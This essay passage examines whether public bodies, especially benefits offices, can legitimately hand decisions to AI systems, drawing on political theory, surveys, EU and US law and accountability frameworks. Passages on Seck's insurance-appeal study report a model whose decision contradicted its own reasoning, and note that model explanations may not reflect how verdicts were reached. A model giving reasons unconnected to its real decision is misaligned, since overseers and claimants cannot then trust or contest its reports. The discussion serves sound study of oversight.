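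Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an illustration. People used to keep books with books and furniture with furniture, but Amazon's software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space and then plots a route for the worker who collects it. The method wastes less, and the workers know its purpose, but none of them could find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way, through a series of sensible improvements that nobody would want to reverse.

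It is unclear how much understanding he requires. If a tax authority uses a program to choose whom to audit, he says citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not in extreme detail, and that knowing the program picks likely evaders isn't enough. He gives three reasons why this is difficult: companies and agencies keep their programs secret, learned systems often can't explain their outputs, and each program depends on many others. Language models have changed the second, since they can explain any decision in plain words and answer questions about it. But Snoswell and colleagues found that researchers have not been checking whether such explanations reflect how a model reached its verdict.

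Defenders of delegation can point out that elected bodies already hand power to experts whose reasoning few people can follow. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates using models that most voters, and probably most members of parliament, couldn't explain. If legitimacy required ordinary citizens to understand the basis for a decision, these arrangements would be illegitimate too. Danaher seems prepared to accept something like this conclusion, since he says in a note that a system only trained specialists can interpret isn't good enough for political purposes.

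Most people would reject his premise before they would reject central banks. Voters can't check an interest-rate decision, but economists outside the bank can, and they criticise it in public. A committee can summon the governor, and a parliament can change the bank's mandate. It seems to be enough that independent critics understand the decision and somebody has the power to act on what they find. An AI system could have such critics if its developer gave outsiders proper access. Without them, it would have a weaker claim to legitimacy than a central bank, however well it performed.

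Central banks are also an easy case because an interest rate applies to everyone. A decision to stop one woman's pension concerns her in particular, and she can't rely on economists to check whether it was justified. The analogy with experts therefore supports using AI to set general policy more than to decide individual cases. This is awkward for the analogy's defenders because disputes about values are largest over general policy.

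Another objection to rule by the wise is that reasonable people disagree about who the wise are, and anyone who chooses them will tend to choose people with congenial views. Danaher leaves this objection aside because he thought it mattered mainly when a fixed elite holds power, but it applies well to language models too. For example, the models that divided Spain's social budget gave widely different shares to pensions. If a government says it will follow the wisest model, it has to say which one that is, and pensioners and young tenants will disagree about the choice.

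Danaher thinks these systems can bring gains, for instance in catching tax evaders, and he doesn't want to dismantle them. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. But the Dutch risk model shows that software can carry the same bias.

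Whether AI reduces participation also depends on how much there was before. When British officials reviewed the water industry, a tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 public submissions into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the work, according to *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). At three minutes per submission, an official would need 2,500 hours to read them all, so the realistic alternative may have been to skim. But 22 hours is only about 1.6 seconds per submission, so no expert can have read more than a small share, and some submissions may have been counted under a theme without anyone reading them.

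AI also makes such letters easier to write. Stokel-Walker quotes Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, who warns that AI could quickly discredit public consultation by flooding it. Stokel-Walker also notes that a British tool already helps people object to planning applications. If officials can't tell whether 10,000 letters came from 10,000 worried residents or from one resident using a chatbot, they have a reason to stop considering the letters at all.

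### Institutions that lose practice

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI systems damage the rule of law, universities, journalism and democratic life by eroding expertise, cutting decision-making short and isolating people from one another. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, stresses that they object to the design of these systems, not necessarily to their misuse. A model as good as the best official would do the same harm, and perhaps more, since an office would have less reason to keep its human officials.

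Delegating decisions to a system can erode the expertise needed to check it. Suppose an office with 200 caseworkers gives its claims to a system and keeps 20 caseworkers for the most difficult files. New staff used to learn on easy claims, which the system now handles. In ten years, when the office needs people who can tell whether the system is still judging well, it will have 20 caseworkers to choose from instead of 200.

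Volokh's proposal has the same difficulty. His panel consists of people who learned to judge by deciding cases, and he admits in a footnote that reliance on AI judges could leave far fewer people who know the law. He expects scholars and activists to take over as evaluators, and they might do it well, but they would never have had to decide a case themselves.

"Destroys" is still too strong a word for the evidence. Institutions have often given up skills without collapsing, and an office can slow the loss by sending a random tenth of its easy claims to people. AI can also strengthen an institution. According to Stokel-Walker, a member of the public in Estonia built an AI tool that found a legislative error the country's officials and members of parliament had missed. The error had let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Hartzog and Silbey's argument is best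 read as a prediction about what happens when an institution stops practising the judgement it exists to supply. It will take years to find out how often that prediction comes true.

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman expected AI adjudication to make the legal system harder to understand and more alienating. They also warned that dividing the work between people and machines would create its own problems.

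### Giving authority and taking it back

The best reply to the claim that machines lack standing is that a legislature could grant it. Legislatures already grant standing to returning officers who draw lots between tied candidates. If a parliament can allow its own members to be chosen by lot, it is hard to see why it could never authorise a machine to decide a claim for a bus pass.

Drawing lots gives both candidates the same chance, and anyone in the room can see how it works. An AI system may lack both advantages. A parliament that authorises one has to trust somebody's account of what it is authorising, and the system may change after the vote. Volokh suggests replacing AI judges every three years through a new competition, which would let the public's changing values influence the choice. A legislature has far less control over a supplier that updates its model every few months. Administrative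 law has its own tests for how much an official may hand over, but the democratic argument depends on the simpler question of whether the people's representatives knew what they were approving.

People who consent to a machine's authority must also be able to change their minds. Suppose parliament withdraws the system's authority after five years, when the office has kept only 20 of its 200 caseworkers. Those 20 can decide 10,000 of the year's 100,000 claims, so 90,000 people will wait. Parliament would have the legal power to take the decision back, but could not use it without leaving claimants unpaid. Hartzog and Silbey's worry therefore matters for legitimacy even to someone who cares only about democratic consent, because consent means much less when it can't practically be withdrawn.

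Individual consent is another possible source of authority. Volokh expects businesses to accept AI arbitrators long before the public accepts AI judges, because both parties can agree to one in advance to save time and money. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, doubts that agreement is enough even in such cases. Writing about construction disputes in England, he argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgement, and that this bears on whether the state should enforce a machine's ruling. Even if consent is enough in arbitration, the argument doesn't extend to welfare benefits, because claimants don't choose who decides their claims.

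### What people accept

Surveys can measure whether people would accept decisions by AI, but not whether those decisions would be legitimate. People have accepted hereditary monarchs who had no good claim to rule, and have refused to pay taxes that a fairly elected parliament was entitled to impose. Some writers still connect acceptance with legitimacy. *Algocracy in the Judiciary* holds that legal legitimacy requires both being right by the relevant norms and social acceptance that grows out of trust.

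An early experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, published in 2020, asked 572 people about European Union decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants thought the existing arrangement, with politicians alone, gave citizens the most opportunity to take part. But they rated the process and results of joint decisions no worse than those of politicians alone. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

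Keeping politicians involved was enough to protect people's opinion of the process and its results, as governments hope when they promise that a person will stay in charge, but it didn't preserve the sense that citizens had a say, as Danaher feared. Participants were judging an arrangement described to them, several years before most people had used a chatbot, and none of them received a decision that affected them.

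People answer quite differently when the question invites them to compare AI with politicians they dislike. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to respondents' data.

| Country or region | Result |
|---|---|
| China | 75% in favour |
| Spain | 66% in favour |
| Italy | 59% in favour |
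| Estonia | 56% in favour |
| European respondents overall | 51% in favour |
| Germany | 54% against |
| Netherlands | 56% against |
| United States | 60% against |
| United Kingdom | 69% against |

These figures count against the claim that the public would never tolerate rule by machine. But the question combined two proposals, so a voter who wanted fewer politicians could say yes without thinking much about the AI. It also didn't specify who would choose the AI's goals. And a respondent could prefer an AI to her representative without trusting either, for example if she rated the representative two out of ten and the AI three.

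More recent surveys also find that support for using AI depends on the task. The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 what role AI should play in various activities. About 70% would give it at least a small role in looking for fraud in government benefit claims, while most wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. Respondents seem to have regarded fraud detection as a technical job, but setting a fraud threshold involves a value judgement, which Pew's question didn't mention. A survey that mentioned it might well get a different answer.

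General trust in AI also varies between countries. In a 2025 study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The question wasn't about government, but a system that most citizens of one country would accept could still meet wide resistance in another, even if it made the same decisions in both.

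Experiments are better than polls for finding out what people object to. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested reactions to human and AI judges. Participants thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair. The gap shrank, and in some comparisons disappeared, when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could interpret. Participants seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that a machine could understand a party's point of view.

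That finding is uncomfortable for philosophers who defend the standing claim, because many of the participants appear to have been making the reliability claim instead, and might change their minds if AI judges proved more accurate. It doesn't refute the philosophers, since people can be mistaken about what they are owed, or not notice its value until they lose it. But if most citizens, after thinking about it, don't share the objection, that is a problem for a theory that says legitimacy depends on reasons citizens can accept.

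Polls also give everyone's view equal weight, though the decisions mainly affect a few people. If 5% of the population claims a benefit, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 50 claimants. The survey could easily show majority support for an AI system that most claimants oppose, and its estimate of claimants' views would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Acceptance matters most among people who lose, so an office could learn more by asking refused applicants whether they understood the decision and thought anyone had listened to them. Some would have received reasons from a caseworker and others from a machine.

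## Rules and designs for dividing decisions between officials and machines

Legislatures had to work out how to delegate power to better-informed bodies long before anyone proposed delegating it to machines. A parliament can't test every medicine or decide every pension claim, so it creates agencies that know more about these things than it does. Administrative law is the set of rules for keeping those agencies to the purpose they were given. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) proposes it as a model for delegating to AI. He writes about using AI systems to govern AI, but a benefits office that uses AI has the same two problems: the system may have information its supervisors lack, and its decisions may serve goals other than theirs.

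### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo draws on the American rules for federal agencies, most of which have an obvious equivalent in a benefits office:

| Rule for agencies | Problem it addresses | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency | The agency might choose its own goals | Parliament or the office's board sets the goal first |
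| Congress must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance | A vague law might give away a decision that legislators meant to keep | Some decisions, such as who is eligible, stay with people |
| The agency must consider the whole record and give its reasons | Judges often can't assess the technical merits | The system records its reasons and what it read when it decides |
| The agency must invite comments on a proposed rule | The agency lacks local knowledge, and the public lacks a say | Claimants and caseworkers comment on a new threshold before it applies |
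| Courts review what the agency did | The agency may break the other rules | A tribunal can overturn the decision |

A guiding principle helps only if it settles the difficult value judgement, and a phrase like "undue hardship" doesn't. The board could instead decide that the office may flag at most ten more honest claimants for each extra fraud it catches. The system could then recalculate the threshold every month without making that judgement itself. The limit would rule out the more aggressive of the two settings described earlier, which flags 13.2 more honest claimants per extra fraud. Caputo suggests a similar division for AI companies' risk thresholds. An AI would do the research and propose a threshold under clear guidance, and an accountable person might still accept or reject it.

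He calls his analysis preliminary and tests none of it. The history of administrative law is mixed evidence, because Australia and the Netherlands both had tribunals, courts and duties to follow the law when their benefit scandals began. Those safeguards didn't prevent Australia's Robodebt scheme, though they eventually helped to end it.

### Stated reasons and real ones

The analogy between AI and agencies is weakest on the duty to give reasons. American courts require an agency to give its true reasons and reject justifications composed afterwards, even plausible ones. A court can check an official's stated reasons against emails and testimony, and an official who lies risks her career. A language model can write fluent reasons for either outcome, and asking it whether those were its real reasons only produces more text.

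There is some evidence that a model's decision can contradict its own reasoning. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, gave a model 11 appeals by patients whose insurers had refused to pay for treatment. In one, the patient had tried only one drug, for too short a time to meet the insurer's conditions, so the refusal should have stood. With both of the common prompting methods Seck tried, the model correctly found that the patient didn't meet the conditions but approved the treatment anyway. One of the methods had made the model first write a long plan setting out when each outcome would be right.

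This is a single case from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and outdated model. Anyone who read the whole answer could also have seen the contradiction. Reasons that fit the decision but had no part in producing it are harder to notice.

An office can test whether a letter gives the real reasons for a system's decision by changing the facts. If a letter refuses a claim because the claimant missed an appointment, the office can run the same file again with the appointment kept. If the system still refuses, the letter gave the wrong reason or an incomplete one. The office can then restore the missed appointment and change the claimant's postcode, which the letter never mentioned. If the decision changes, the letter left something out. An office can repeat this on thousands of files, but it can't make a caseworker forget a file and decide it again. In this respect, a machine's reasons may be easier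 to check than a person's. Caputo thinks that techniques for inspecting a model's workings could give courts a better guarantee than they get from human agencies.

Testing an old decision this way requires the original file, the instructions and the same version of the model, and agencies might not keep them. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that new American guidance offers no single rule for which AI-related materials agencies should preserve.

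### European rules for reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the person has explicitly consented to, or a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need such a law. Under the other two exceptions, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give her own view and to contest the decision. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) interprets the article as a qualified prohibition, which would bind an office even if no claimant complained.

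An office might try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign each one, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the German credit agency SCHUFA had scored a loan applicant, and a bank employee made the final decision to refuse her. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Commentators on Mondaq conclude that human intervention must involve real deliberation and not be "pretended".

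That standard is sensible but hard to apply. Reviewers may accept nearly every recommendation because the system is very good or because they have stopped reading, and Article 22 doesn't require an office to find out which.

According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court held in a second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The ruling is close to the American requirement to give true reasons, and an office that sends out a model's explanation without testing it may not comply.

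The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that govern access to essential services. *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also tell people that the system is helping to decide their case, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

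Neither article sets a minimum time per file or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy, because the bias tends to survive training and warnings. Six months is a short time to keep logs, given how long Robodebt lasted. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can drop this rule for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

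These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Benefit systems come under the earlier date, since Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places access to essential services in the first group. But according to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, a public authority has until 2 August 2030 to make an existing system comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. An office that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies, though the GDPR would apply throughout.

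The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also now allows organisations that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, though only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. Without such data, an office can't easily check whether its threshold affects a minority more harshly.

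### American rules for agencies

In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in *Memo 25-21* from the White House budget office (OMB). The memo covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by the system should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't meet the minimum requirements must stop using the system, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

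Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the American high-impact category, whereas in Europe real human involvement can take a decision out of Article 22. But the American definition also has a weakness, which is the phrase "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. If the same reasoning applied to benefits, an office could argue that its risk scores also fall outside it because they only support the caseworker who reads them.

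Compliance has been patchy. The deadline for the minimum practices was April 2026. An inspector general examined five high-impact systems at the IRS and found that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no record of data-quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. The other three had assessments that followed guidance older than the memo. Staff said they had checked the data, and they may have, but nobody outside their teams could confirm it from the records.

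Department of Homeland Security staff may not deny a benefit solely on the basis of AI output. In September 2026 the department kept this rule but allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in its AI policy, including the prohibitions, if the officer documents the reasons and the exception is consistent with other law and government-wide policy (MeriTalk, *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects, in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, that there is no independent review, public notice or expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he says. Some power to make exceptions is reasonable in an emergency, but an undisclosed waiver can last long after the emergency ends.

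### Keeping someone answerable

Legal rules for reviewers don't settle who should be held responsible for a decision that involved many people and a machine. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if responsibility is lost because people wrongly assign it to the machine. They argue that institutions create these sinks through the way they design and buy systems, and that AI doesn't make them inevitable.

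Their argument for keeping responsibility with people is about incentives. Institutions hold officials to account through the fear of losing a job, status or liberty. Engineers could build a system that responded to penalties, but they or its operators could remove that response at any moment. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that AI should work like a bureaucracy's files and procedures, which extend what officials can do without taking any blame. They propose three rules:

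1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability.
2. Make sure people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. Use AI only where it doesn't weaken the institution's legitimacy or its long-term stability.

The first rule requires that anyone who takes the blame for a decision also had some discretion over it. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities had none in practice when DOGE put his name on its letters. Discretion over a single case may not be enough. A caseworker who keeps seeing the same error needs to be able to reach someone who can switch the system off, and FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that agencies should name that person before they deploy anything.

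Schmitz and Bryson are too confident about the second rule, because they think officials can always check outputs as long as laws and decisions stay readable. In their example, a system highlights disputed points in two documents, and an official can check the result by reading both. But she can find out what a summary left out only by reading the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. She also can't check a fraud threshold the system proposes against the correct one, because there isn't one. Applied strictly, the rule allows less delegation than they suggest.

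The third rule rests partly on the value of disagreement among officials. Officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. An office that replaces them with one system may carry out a new minister's orders faster, including orders that its old staff would have resisted.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) offers more everyday advice to people who use models to research and draft policy. Its five principles are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, policymakers should keep the ability to work without the model, check its claims against original sources and name a person accountable for each decision. They should also look for groups that the model's training text neglects, and disclose more about the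 model's role when it contributed substance than when it only polished the wording.

Fourie and colleagues compare a model to a calculator that understands nothing, but their advice doesn't depend on that comparison, since an office should check even a brilliant adviser's sources. Following it would have prevented some known mistakes, such as the Quebec arbitrator's reliance on rulings that didn't exist. Neither their paper nor Schmitz and Bryson's tests whether offices make better decisions after adopting its proposals.

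### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Seck's main proposal is a program meant to recognise when a person should decide. It breaks a decision into nine kinds of step, such as gathering documents, checking rules one at a time and arguing against its own provisional answer. A later step reads the record of this work and assigns the case to one of four levels. At the lower two levels the decision takes effect, though a tenth of second-level cases go to a spot check. At the upper two the program waits for a person.

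The program also keeps a record that is hard to falsify. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the program calculates

fingerprint of entry *i* = SHA-256(fingerprint of entry *i* − 1, followed by entry *i*)

Altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so an auditor who holds a copy of the latest one can detect the change. This protects the record, but it can't show that the recorded reasons produced the decision.

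Seck compared the program with the two simpler prompting methods on the same 11 insurance appeals. The reported scores are each one higher than the paper's own case-by-case results support:

| | Reported as right | Right, case by case | Errors sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seck's program | 10 | 9 | 2 of 2 |
| Single prompt | 6 | 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Plan first, then decide | 5 | 4 | 0 of 7 |

Catching both errors is the important result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The program sent six or seven of the 11 cases to a person (the paper is inconsistent about one of them). Picking seven at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time (7/11 × 6/10), and picking six, 27%. The simpler methods could not catch theirs because Seck's prompts didn't include referral to a person among the four outcomes they offered. Seck also chose the cases to expose faults that the program was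 designed to avoid. He acknowledges that 11 cases in one field are too few for confident claims about accuracy.

In one of the two errors, the program's self-criticism turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A patient wanted surgery at two levels of the spine but qualified for only one. The program first approved only one level, then approved both after challenging its own answer. It also failed its second challenge, so it sent the case to a person. Repeated failures of this kind may therefore be a useful warning even when the self-criticism makes the answer worse.

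The idea deserves a larger test, using a few hundred ordinary cases and comparing it with a simple alternative that can also refer cases to staff. The workload matters as much as the accuracy. If an office with 100,000 claims referred them at the same rate, its staff would have to decide 55,000 to 64,000 of them. Ordinary claims are easier than Seck's cases, so the real number would probably be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

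### Four questions for a benefits office

Offices also need a way to sort decisions before they choose a design. Four questions cover most of what the scandals and the legal rules have in common:

| | Correcting arithmetic | Setting the fraud threshold | Changing who is eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an accountable body already settled the value choice? | Yes, in the benefit rules | Only if it has fixed the trade-off | No, this is the value choice |
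| Can the office detect errors? | Yes, by recalculating | Partly | Slowly, and never completely |
| Can it reverse them? | Usually | Partly | Rarely in full |
| Can the person affected contest them? | Yes, if the letter shows the sum | She can contest a flag, but hardly the threshold | Mainly through courts and elections |

**Correcting arithmetic.** An office can delegate this almost completely. A language model can find the figures on a payslip and an ordinary program can add them up. The danger is that the calculation includes an unnoticed assumption, as it did when Robodebt averaged people's incomes. The office should therefore delegate only calculations for which it has the actual inputs. It can also make mistakes easier to reverse by paying increases at once but delaying reductions until the claimant has had time to reply.

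**Setting the fraud threshold.** If the board has fixed the trade-off between missing fraud and flagging honest claimants, a system can calculate the matching threshold and adjust it as fraud changes. If the board hasn't, the system would be making that value judgement itself. Investigations show which flagged claimants were honest, but the office can find missed fraud only if it also checks some unflagged claims at random. Back payment can make up for a delayed benefit, but not for an eviction caused by the delay. The office can reduce that harm by continuing to pay while it investigates, but it will lose more money to real fraud.

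A claimant can contest a flag more easily than the threshold that produced it. If she wins her appeal, she clears her own name, but the same threshold will flag the next person like her. The office could publish the trade-off and the share of flagged claimants who turned out to be honest, and let claimants' organisations challenge them. It can do this without revealing triggers that would help fraudsters avoid detection.

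**Changing who is eligible.** The answer to the first question rules out delegating this decision to an AI system, and the other answers also weigh against it. A reform's effects may take years to appear, and by then people will have arranged their lives around it. Someone who knows she no longer qualifies may never apply, so she will have no refusal to appeal. A system can still estimate costs, look for conflicts with other laws and write the best case against the minister's plan.

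Good answers to the other three questions can't make up for a bad answer to the first. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor data or calibration, from political errors, which are failures to define and authorise a trade-off between values. Better monitoring and appeals can reduce administrative errors, but they can't replace missing authorisation. Robodebt would have done badly on all four questions, but the questions are partly based on it, so it can't confirm that the test works. An office could try the questions on past decisions that went well, to see whether the test would have blocked those too.

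### How the answers change with the objection

People who agree on this test may still divide the work differently, depending on what they think is wrong with AI:

| | AI can't make value judgements | AI makes them unreliably | AI makes them well but lacks standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Delegate | Delegate, with random checks | Delegate, with an official answerable |
| Fraud threshold | People choose the trade-off, and the system calculates | The system may also propose a trade-off, which people test and choose | The system may make the best proposal, but the board must adopt it |
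| Eligibility | Research and drafting | Also forecasts and criticism, which people check | It may write the whole bill, but only parliament can pass it |

In practice, people disagree little over who should do the arithmetic or cast the final vote on eligibility, and most over how much weight to give AI advice. Someone who thinks AI can't judge would give a model's recommendation on the threshold no weight, while someone who objects only to AI's standing to decide might want the board to explain any departure from it.

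The reviewer's job also depends on what AI lacks. If AI can't make value judgements, she has to make them herself, preferably before she sees the system's suggestion. If AI is merely unreliable, her job is to catch errors, and the office can reduce her role as good audits accumulate. If AI lacks only the standing to decide, she has to adopt the decision and answer for it, so her role remains even if she never changes anything. A second caseworker may be excellent at finding mistakes in payslips, but adopting a threshold requires someone with authority, such as a minister, who would be a poor choice for checking payslips. Laws that simply require human oversight don't specify which of these people an office needs.

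### The case against heavy oversight

Every check uses time that officials could spend on something else. If an office spent half an hour reviewing each of its 100,000 claims, it would need 50,000 hours a year, or about 31 full-time officials. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture raised this problem after staff reductions. It is a good argument against having a person review every file, but a weaker one against human review in general, because an agency with few reviewers can assign them to the cases where errors do the most harm.

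Delaying the introduction of an AI system can also leave bad human decisions in place. Rules such as the AI Act apply when an office introduces an AI system, but an office with careless caseworkers and a six-month backlog can carry on without an impact assessment. Caputo notes that faults are often easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person.

Suppose caseworkers get 10% of 100,000 yearly claims wrong. Managers think there is a 70% chance that a new system would get 6% wrong and a 30% chance that it would get 20% wrong. They have four options:

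| Option | Expected wrong decisions in the first year |
|---|---|
| Keep the caseworkers | 10,000 |
| Use the system for every claim at once | 10,200 |
| Try it on a tenth of claims for the whole year | 10,020 |
| Try it on a tenth for three months, then use whichever is better | about 7,900 |

The short trial is by far the best option, and it needs little checking. In a sample of 500 of the system's decisions, experts would find about 30 errors if the system is good and about 100 if it is bad. A year-long trial does no better during that year than changing nothing. Oversight that quickly shows whether the system is good can therefore protect claimants better than either rushing to adopt it or testing it for a year.

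The calculation counts all mistakes equally, although wrongly stopping a disabled man's only income is worse than overpaying someone by €20. It also covers only mistakes that experts can find in a file. Three months is too short to learn whether honest people have stopped applying, and their names won't be in any file. The office would have to keep looking for them after the launch, for instance by asking food banks and doctors about people they see who receive no benefits.
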